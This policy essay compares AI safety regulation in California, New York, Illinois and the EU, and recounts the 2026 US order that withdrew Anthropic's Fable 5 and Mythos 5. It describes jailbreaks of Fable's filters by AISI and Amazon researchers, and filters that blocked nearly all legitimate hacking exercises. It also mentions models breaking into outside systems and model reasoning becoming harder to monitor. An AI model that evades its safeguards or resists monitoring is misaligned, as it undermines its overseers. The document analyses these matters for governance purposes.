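Companies have a reason to promise less once the state can penalise them for breaking a promise. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm avoids a penalty by carrying out its plan. Under SB 53, a firm can also avoid one by putting less in the plan. Changing "will" to "may" takes no work and removes a possible violation. A lawyer reviewing the draft would probably suggest it, and OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

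The evidence so far fits this prediction but does not prove it. OpenAI did not withdraw the *Preparedness Framework* when it published the new one, so it promised no less overall. It put the vaguer promises in the document it designated for legal purposes, but a summary written to satisfy two legal systems might be vague anyway. Anthropic's largest retreat came in February 2026, a month after the act took effect, but the company blamed competition. That explanation is believable because the old commitment would have been expensive to keep whether or not a court could enforce it.

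Some pressures discourage vague frameworks. A company must cover all ten subjects, so a developer that had never written about, say, the security of unreleased weights now has to. Customers, employees and journalists can compare frameworks, and a company that weakens its own must publicly explain why. These pressures probably prevent the emptiest documents, but they do much less to stop a company from replacing a specific promise with a vaguer one that also satisfies the law.

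### The state's use of other laws

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. At the same hearing, an official from the governor's emergency services office said the Hugging Face breach had not met the act's threshold for reporting an incident. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but Mission Local reports that the company called for a stronger SB 53 after the breach.

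In November, the California Department of Justice sued OpenAI under the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, rather than under SB 53. It accused the company of having "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which sounds like an SB 53 claim. The department asked for penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

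SB 53 allows a penalty 400 times as large as the older laws do, but it provides no other remedy when a company breaks its framework. California must use the older laws to seek court-ordered changes at OpenAI and to recover the company's profits. The unfair competition law also covers any unfair or fraudulent business practice, so the state's case does not have to depend on the wording of OpenAI's framework.

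A lawsuit could also supply some of the evidence that SB 53 leaves with the company. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow (2026) that discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial might keep much of it private.

Groups outside government cannot sue for SB 53's penalties, so they have also used the older Unfair Competition Law. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over the dangers of their models, in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). By early December, the attorney general had not announced any case seeking SB 53 penalties.

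### New York and Illinois

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. The act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and it uses the same 10²⁶ threshold, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes.

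The main difference is who supervises companies. California assigned incident reports to its emergency services office and enforcement to the attorney general, but no agency is responsible for examining frameworks. New York is creating an office for frontier AI inside its Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers. The office will assess large developers and publish yearly reports. New York requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Companies still won't need the new office's approval to release a model, but an agency that reads every framework could notice when one company promises much less than the others.

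Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires yearly independent audits, starting in January 2028, of whether large developers followed their frameworks. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive the full reports, and the public will get redacted summaries, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Wiener predicted in February that audits could return in California under its next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have investigated the Midas Project's allegation properly. But a compliance audit would still measure a company against its own framework, even if that framework promised little.

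## The European AI Office and the Code of Practice

Under the EU AI Act, a frontier developer has to show its internal safety work to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the act against makers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand a company's documents, test its models and require it to withdraw a model. However, a company does not need the Office's approval to release a model. It can start selling the model in Europe on the day it files its report on that model, and the full report may follow up to three weeks later.

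### The duties in Article 55

The act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's, and the European Commission is reviewing it.

*Article 55* of the act, as reproduced by RGPD, requires the company to test such a model, including by attacking it, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks from developing, selling and using it. The company must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and cyberattack. These duties have applied to newly released models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to bring older ones into line.

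Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or which risks are too high. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the code's Safety and Security chapter went far beyond what the industry was then doing.

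### How a company accepts a risk

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute reproduces, starts with a safety framework that must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

For each of the four risks, the company defines tiers according to what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the model has reached. The company describes the safeguards required at each tier and estimates when its models will reach the next one. It must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case its tests underestimate the model's capabilities or its safeguards fail.

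The company may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, and assess it again. California's law has no such requirement.

The company still sets its own risk tiers. Heron's developer, for example, might set its critical biology tier at the point where novices using the model perform as well as professional virologists. A model just short of that level could still be very dangerous. The Code gives no figure that this tier would violate, but it does require "appropriate" tiers and a justification for them, so the AI Office can challenge the reasoning behind a weak threshold.

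At least once a year after releasing a model, or sooner if something suggests the framework is failing, the company must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it. It must record any departures and the reasons for them. The Code does not require the company to send this assessment to the Office, though the Office can ask for it.

### The report on each model

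Before release, the company also writes a Safety and Security Model Report, which resembles a safety case. It must contain a detailed argument that the model's risks are acceptable, the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would stop holding, and an account of how the company decided to proceed. The evidence includes the relevant test results, how the testers ran and scored each test, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, though the Office can ask for more.

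For Heron, this would give the Office some of the jailbreak transcripts that the system card omits. The Office would learn little about how imaginative the attackers were from five samples out of 2,000 hours of attacks, so its right to ask for more is important.

| Document | When the AI Office receives it |
|---|---|
| Framework | Within five business days of the company's final approval, which must come within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model with systemic risk and at least two weeks before its release |
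| Model Report | By the release date, or up to 15 business days later if the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim report |
| Outside evaluators' reports | With the Model Report, if they are available and confidentiality agreements allow |
| Updated Model Report | Within five business days of the company's approval, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions |
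| Detailed records of the model's design, tests and safeguards, and of key decisions | On request |

The company must send the framework without redactions. It may redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it.

The permitted delay makes the Model Report a weaker check on release. An interim report must include the company's argument for proceeding, but not the test results or the outside evaluators' findings. If Heron's developer used the full 15 business days, the Office would lack most of the evidence for that argument during the first three weeks of sales. Even without a delay, customers may have the model before the Office has time to read the report.

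How the rules apply to internal deployment is less clear. The company must judge the risks acceptable before using Heron for its own work, but the report is due only when the company places the model on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* indicates that the rules can also apply to a model used in internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. A company that uses Heron only for its own research might therefore have to tell the Office much less than one that uses it to run customer service.

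### Outside evaluators and the two exceptions

The Code normally requires a company to have independent outsiders test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. These outsiders may not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. They need relevant expertise, secure systems and adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests.

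Under the Code, outside evaluators chosen by the company must test the model itself before release, which METR is not required to do when it reviews Anthropic's risk reports. Neither METR nor the Code's evaluators have a veto, but the company must explain in its Model Report whether and how the Code's evaluators influenced its release decision.

The Code lets a company skip outside testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from trivial differences, and the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. This makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. But a model released before the Code appeared can also serve as the reference, even if it never went through the Code's full process, as long as the company has no reasonable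 grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

The other exception applies when the company cannot find qualified evaluators. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The rule is sensible while few organisations can do this work, but a company could describe the job so narrowly, or offer such poor terms, that nobody suitable applies. The company must justify its use of either exception in the Model Report, so the Office can at least look for this.

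After release, the company must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning where available and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay their publications by more than 30 business days.

### Who owns, monitors, checks and oversees the risk

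Commitment 8 of the Code covers responsibility inside the company. It lists four tasks and describes an arrangement that the Office will presume is sufficient. A company may organise itself differently as long as responsibilities remain clear.

| Task | Who does it in the suggested arrangement | What it would mean for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Own the risk | Executives who run activities such as research or products | The head of research makes sure the team tests Heron and repairs weak safeguards |
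| Support and monitor | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products | The chief risk officer carries out the risk assessment and follows how research manages the danger |
| Provide assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate | The auditor tells the board whether the process is adequate |
| Oversee | A board committee or another suitable independent body | The committee questions the executives and the auditor |

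Separating the first two tasks partly meets Braithwaite's condition that the people who can say no should be independent of the managers whose output is at stake. But Commitment 8 does not give the chief risk officer a veto. If the head of research and the chief executive want to launch Heron, the officer can object, but the Code does not require anyone to report the objection itself to the AI Office.

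In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how companies should interpret this commitment. It focuses on how to divide the four tasks, the area it finds most in need of clarification. The study bases its interpretation on the rule's wording, purpose and surrounding law, and relates the Code to good practice in other safety-critical industries. It sets priorities for companies and provides a detailed checklist for dividing the tasks.

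A checklist would help the Office compare companies and notice, for example, that one has given the same person responsibility for products and for monitoring their risks. It is less useful for finding out whether the people in these posts do the work. The Nimrod project had a team that owned the risk and an independent adviser that signed off, and neither read the reports properly. The Code tries to deal with this by requiring enough staff, money, information and computing power for each task, and by asking companies to promote a "healthy risk culture". One suggested sign of such a culture is an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, but an outsider would learn more from seeing what happened after someone raised one.

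### Powers in force since August 2026

The Commission's online edition of the act sets out the main powers in Articles 91, 92 and 93, and the fines in Article 101. The Office could use these powers if, for example, it doubted the jailbreak figures in Heron's Model Report.

The AI Office can begin by demanding documents under Article 91, including the transcripts and the memo recording the sign-off. The company must supply them by the deadline, and it can be fined for ignoring the request or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

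If the documents do not show whether the company has complied, Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate Heron itself, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The Office can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Before asking for access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and procedures, which can help the Office decide what to test.

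Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may ask a company for a model's weights and source code, and for the same access that employees have. It can make the company switch off logging that would show what the evaluators were doing. It may appoint outside experts, but must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months. The Commission can fine a company that refuses access, whereas METR needed Anthropic's agreement to get access similar to an employee's.

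These articles do not provide for visits to a developer's offices or interviews with its staff. Mondaq notes that the Office does have such powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model. A chatbot could be such a system, so the Office may be able to get some of the same evidence through those powers.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to comply with certain duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also require new safeguards if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The company may offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The Commission could then enforce a promise to repair Heron's filter in a way that it cannot enforce an ordinary line in a safety framework.

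The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, compared with California's limit of $1 million per violation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must present its preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

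Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that might lead to a fine. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage and an initial finding that the company has broken the act. This power is the nearest European equivalent to a veto over release. To block a release, the Office would have to know about the problem before launch, but the document most likely to reveal one isn't due until launch day. The Commission could still order a withdrawal later, though this would not retrieve published weights.

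The Office is also still acquiring what it needs to use these powers. In September 2026 the Commission was building its own secure test environments so it would not have to rely only on companies' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies under the act. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but on 26 August Borak (2026) had already quoted a Commission spokesman about the requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about enforcement that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des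 dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) describes the post and reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received requests.

One set of questions covered safety and security, including independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other covered copyright and the data companies had used for training. In October, Virkkunen said that the safety questions had gone to about ten companies with the most advanced models and the copyright questions to about 20, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24 (*Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Mondaq reports that the copyright questions alone went to more than 30 companies, which doesn't fit Virkkunen's figures. Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

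Under Article 91, which governs models, a company that receives one of these letters "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 provides for fines if it does not. Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", which makes a reply sound optional, as it is for simple requests under the act's separate rules for AI systems.

The Office sent the requests after a summer in which models from several companies had broken into outside computer systems. It might have sent them anyway, since it had received its enforcement powers only three weeks earlier. In October the Commission was still reviewing the answers, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which notes that a request does not in itself mean a company has broken the act. By early December the Commission had announced no fine or order against a model as a result of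 the requests.

### Whose definitions the Office enforces

Virkkunen told reporters in October that the EU had sufficient tools to deal with AI systems that escape control, noting that the rules cover a model's whole life and that the Scientific Panel advises the Office. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access alone will not be enough, because the Office has to judge companies largely by the companies' own definitions. Companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and these judgements can look like technical facts by the time they reach a regulator.

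One of Martino Lena's examples comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When Astra refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This choice is cautious because it risks overstating the danger rather than missing it. Another company could count refusals as failures and report a much lower score for an equally capable model.

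A second example is harder to settle with better scoring. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become more difficult to monitor, but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment, the training meant to give it acceptable goals. More tests could measure how much monitoring had deteriorated, but they could not determine how much deterioration a company should accept.

Martino Lena proposes that the Office keep a public list of the points at which companies have to make such judgements. Each company would state what it chose at each point and why. Companies would still make their own choices, but the Office could see which choices were unusual and ask the companies about them.

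The criticism slightly overstates the disclosure problem. The Code already requires a company to explain in its Model Report how it scored its tests and to justify accepting the risk. If OpenAI's report follows the Code, the Office should be able to find out how the company treated refusals, even if the system card had left it out. However, the Code lacks a common format that would make such explanations easy to compare.

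Martino Lena's argument about the definitions is the more convincing one. The Code often asks for the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond "best practice". Best practice means whatever developers of these models accept as the best way to manage risk. If they all become less careful about something, the benchmark may fall too. The Code also requires looking at relevant research, which limits this problem but does not remove it.

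If the Office tests Heron and finds a serious danger, it can use the Commission's powers under Article 93 to demand safeguards, even if Heron has not reached any tier that the company considers unacceptable. But it can do this only for models it has examined closely, and it would still need to explain why the remaining risk was too high. For other models, the Office will mostly be judging a company's argument by the company's own criteria.

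The Commission has begun to supply some standards for outside evaluation. Virkkunen said it had sent companies guidance with the August requests on how to carry out such evaluation, including the need for expertise and enough time. The guidance would make it harder to pass off a hurried test as an independent check. It does not settle how dangerous a model may be, which is the judgement Martino Lena most wants companies to expose.

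### What a company gains by signing

A company that signs the Code gets a recognised way to show that it complies with the act. The AI Office offers signatories particular support, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which could reduce it.

Signing the Code probably gives a company some protection, but much less than an exemption from liability would. According to the Code's objectives, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", although Martino Lena describes it as creating a presumption of compliance. The act reserves that presumption for companies that meet formal European standards, and only for the duties those standards cover. Even a company that followed every step in the Code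 could therefore have to defend its decision, though it would probably be in a stronger position than one with no recognised process.

A developer that does not sign the code has the same duties under the act as one that does. Unless it complies with a European standard, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" (*Article 55*), which the Commission assesses. The guidelines ask it to file a report explaining how it intends to comply. Non-signatories can design their own process more freely, but they have to explain more of it, and the Office may find their substitute for a measure such as outside evaluation inadequate.

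### What the public can see

Companies file their documents through a secure platform, and the act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information. The public has no general right to read the full frameworks or Model Reports. Officials are therefore best placed to notice when a filing contradicts a company's public statements, but they may not be free to disclose the contradiction.

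The Code requires companies to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies can remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A Model Report summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment and the safeguards, but a company need not publish one for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a public summary, so a reader who finds its promises vague cannot tell whether the full version given to the AI Office is more specific.

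METR can say whether Anthropic's redactions affect its findings, but the Code does not call for the AI Office or anyone else to make a similar statement about a company's summary. Outside evaluators may fill part of this gap, because the Code lets them control the publication of their findings, subject to any confidentiality agreements.

People who work with AI developers can also report possible violations to the Office through a confidential channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The experts who had led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended such a channel when the Commission published the Code in July 2025. The Office could learn through it about the kind of internal disagreement that a Model Report leaves out, but it will keep what it receives confidential too.

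If the Commission moves towards a fine, the accused company can see the evidence against it, except for other parties' protected business secrets. Competitors, researchers and journalists have no comparable right under the implementing regulation. The Commission has not published the companies' answers to its August requests, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether the Office has tested the companies' reasoning or only collected it.

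## The US order that withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted its last restrictions on 30 June, before any court had ruled on whether it had the power to impose them. The letter came seven weeks before the European AI Office gained the power to make a company withdraw a model.

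### Anthropic's argument for releasing Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters on hacking tasks. It released Mythos 5 without those filters, and only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows how much capability the filters had to block. In one test, models tried to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4 per cent of attempts, compared with 8.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, until then the most capable model Anthropic offered to the public.

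After its usual internal review, Anthropic placed the model in the lower of its two tiers for cyber risk, which covers models that still need human help to run a large attack. It still judged the model strong enough to need extra, layered safeguards. Anthropic trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A detector screened every conversation by reading the model's internal activity and passed suspicious ones to a second AI system that could block them. When that system blocked a conversation, Fable's users usually got an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days to look for attacks the filters had missed.

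Anthropic deliberately made the filters broad enough to catch many harmless requests, as a margin for error. At launch it said the filters affected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. In one set of 410 hacking exercises the filters activated 407 times, although the exercises did not include attempts to evade them.

Anthropic relied on its own staff, the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers to check whether users could deliberately evade Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), they spent thousands of hours on this and found no universal jailbreak, which is a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic doubted that any developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak. It wanted jailbreaks to be either narrow or very resource-intensive to find, and it expected its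 monitoring to catch the rest. By this argument, Fable was about as risky as models already on sale.

The number of hours spent testing is a poor measure of how close the testers came to a universal jailbreak. AISI attacked the launch version and within a few hours had a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. After about two days it could also make the model take several malicious steps in a row, though not complete a long attack. AISI cautioned that its testing time was compressed and did not measure how Fable compared with other models. Anthropic disclosed at launch that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. It released Fable knowing that skilled attackers could get partway to one in days, and trusting that the remaining work would take them long enough for it to notice.

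### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies much of its computing, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable on its own initiative. A source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

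Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers' prompts led Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Officials spent much of Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without giving details. Chief executive Dario Amodei argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. Fable's users had lost access.

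In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to the models anywhere in the world. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, and gave no technical detail about the jailbreak.

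The order did not fit the reported problem well. It let Americans keep using Fable, although they could use Amazon's technique as easily as foreigners could. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from other users. A flaw in Fable's filters also does not explain why the order restricted Mythos 5, which never had those filters.

### What officials said and how Anthropic replied

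Officials gave their reasons in interviews and on social media. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on 13 June that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak, and that the government had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused, so the government "reluctantly" issued the order and would lift it once Anthropic had patched the flaw. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency because it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

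In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness". Sources in the article said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of a 2 June executive order, which set up voluntary cooperation on frontier models. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a further worry about China, which would help explain why the controls covered Mythos 5.

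Anthropic, or people close to it, disputed most of this.

| Subject | Officials' account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| The launch | Anthropic knew that a jailbreak could happen and released Fable anyway. | It told the government the release date several times and received explicit approval. |
| The calls on 12 June | Officials spent hours asking for action, and the company dismissed the problem. | It got a 90-minute deadline without details, and it never refused to fix anything. |
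| The jailbreak | A bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious by definition. | The bypass was narrow and gave users nothing they could not get from other public models. |
| Chinese access | An organisation tied to the Chinese Communist Party had been given access to Mythos. | It had already withdrawn that access, and officials did not raise China when they discussed the Fable jailbreak. |

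The two accounts of Friday may conflict less than they seem to. A company may think it is cooperating when it asks for evidence before acting and says that what it has seen is minor, but an official who believes there is an emergency will take that response as a refusal.

The officials' argument was stronger than Anthropic's comparison with weaker models suggests. They told Axios that they saw no similar threat from other models on the market, because none was as capable as Mythos. A jailbreak of a weaker model can release only that model's abilities, while Fable's filters restricted a model that could turn most of those Firefox crashes into working attacks. On the first day, nobody in government could have known how much Amazon's technique could unlock. Taking Fable down for a few days would have cost Anthropic money and annoyed its customers, but it would have given both sides time to find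 out.

Later evidence mostly favours Anthropic on the technical question. Anthropic repeated the work in Amazon's report with other models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. She thought the researchers had asked the questions that ordinary defenders ask.

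These comparisons show that the results in Amazon's report were unremarkable, but not what the same technique would have produced on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and the government had published nothing to contradict this by the time it lifted the order.

Anthropic also understated the problem at first. Its 12 June statement mentioned only the discovery of minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it first mentioned the exploit code on 30 June. Anthropic later listed exploit development among the things Fable's filters are supposed to stop. It calls the Amazon case borderline, but a filter seems to have let through the kind of output it was built to block. Officials were right that there was something to fix, even if the danger was small.

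Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Anthropic was challenging that in court. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme case of national-security caution. Written reasons for the order would have helped outsiders judge its motive.

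### Export law and remote access

Export controls normally apply to sending goods, software or technical information abroad. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

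Applying these rules to the use of a model was new. A Fable user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the weights stay where they are. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies had relied on those opinions ever since, and the opinions were still on the department's website. Mayer Brown also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress that would give the department power over remote access, which legislators would hardly need to grant if the department already had it.

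Mayer Brown also found that the department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The firm found that nobody had used the military-intelligence rule, which is tied to particular countries, to require a licence for all foreigners. But it thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

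Giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" it, and potential access alone is not a release. The department could argue that users can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing, because the rules exempt the machine-readable version of a program even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It suggests the department's case would be stronger for access by foreign Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights.

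Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for lifting it. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the statute requires for controls on emerging technology.

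A customer, the American legal-software company Legion LegalTech, which has developers in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that no existing export category covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It dropped the case once it could use Fable again, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. No judge ruled on the department's theory, so the department could use the same kind of letter against another developer.

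### The terms of return

Mythos 5 returned first, on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide it to more than 100 trusted American companies and federal agencies. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved.

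Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. The government could approve the users of Mythos 5 by name, whereas for Fable it had to accept that the filters would work no matter who used the model. Fable returned on 1 July, the day after the department lifted the remaining controls.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure does not cover other techniques. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. This affects programmers and security teams, some of whom had already complained that Fable blocked ordinary defensive work. Anthropic says a later version, Fable 5.1, allows some of the vulnerability discovery that Fable 5 blocked.

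CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair summary, the government's own specialists thought well of the filters that the order had treated as a national security risk. Both the order and CAISI's view could still be defensible, since a strong filter may not be strong enough for a model this capable, but officials had not said how strong it needed to be.

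Anthropic also promised that when a future model significantly advances abilities that matter to national security, it will give government testers expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, along with staff support and computing power. It will notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. It did not commit to a fixed number of days for testing or promise to wait for the government's agreement.

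Lutnick used stronger terms, writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. Yet Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) notes that the executive order of 2 June stated that the government was not creating a licensing regime for AI models. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the lifting of the controls but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" that companies could not predict.

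### Why the safety argument did not settle the matter

Anthropic had a written policy, a named person who decided on risk, outside testers and a system card of more than 300 pages. Officials nonetheless asked it in June to withdraw the model, and were not interested in how carefully it had decided to release it. The judges whom Krieger, Best and Edelman studied, by contrast, often accepted an employer's procedures as a sign of fair treatment.

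The main reason, I would suggest to anyone comparing the cases, is timing.

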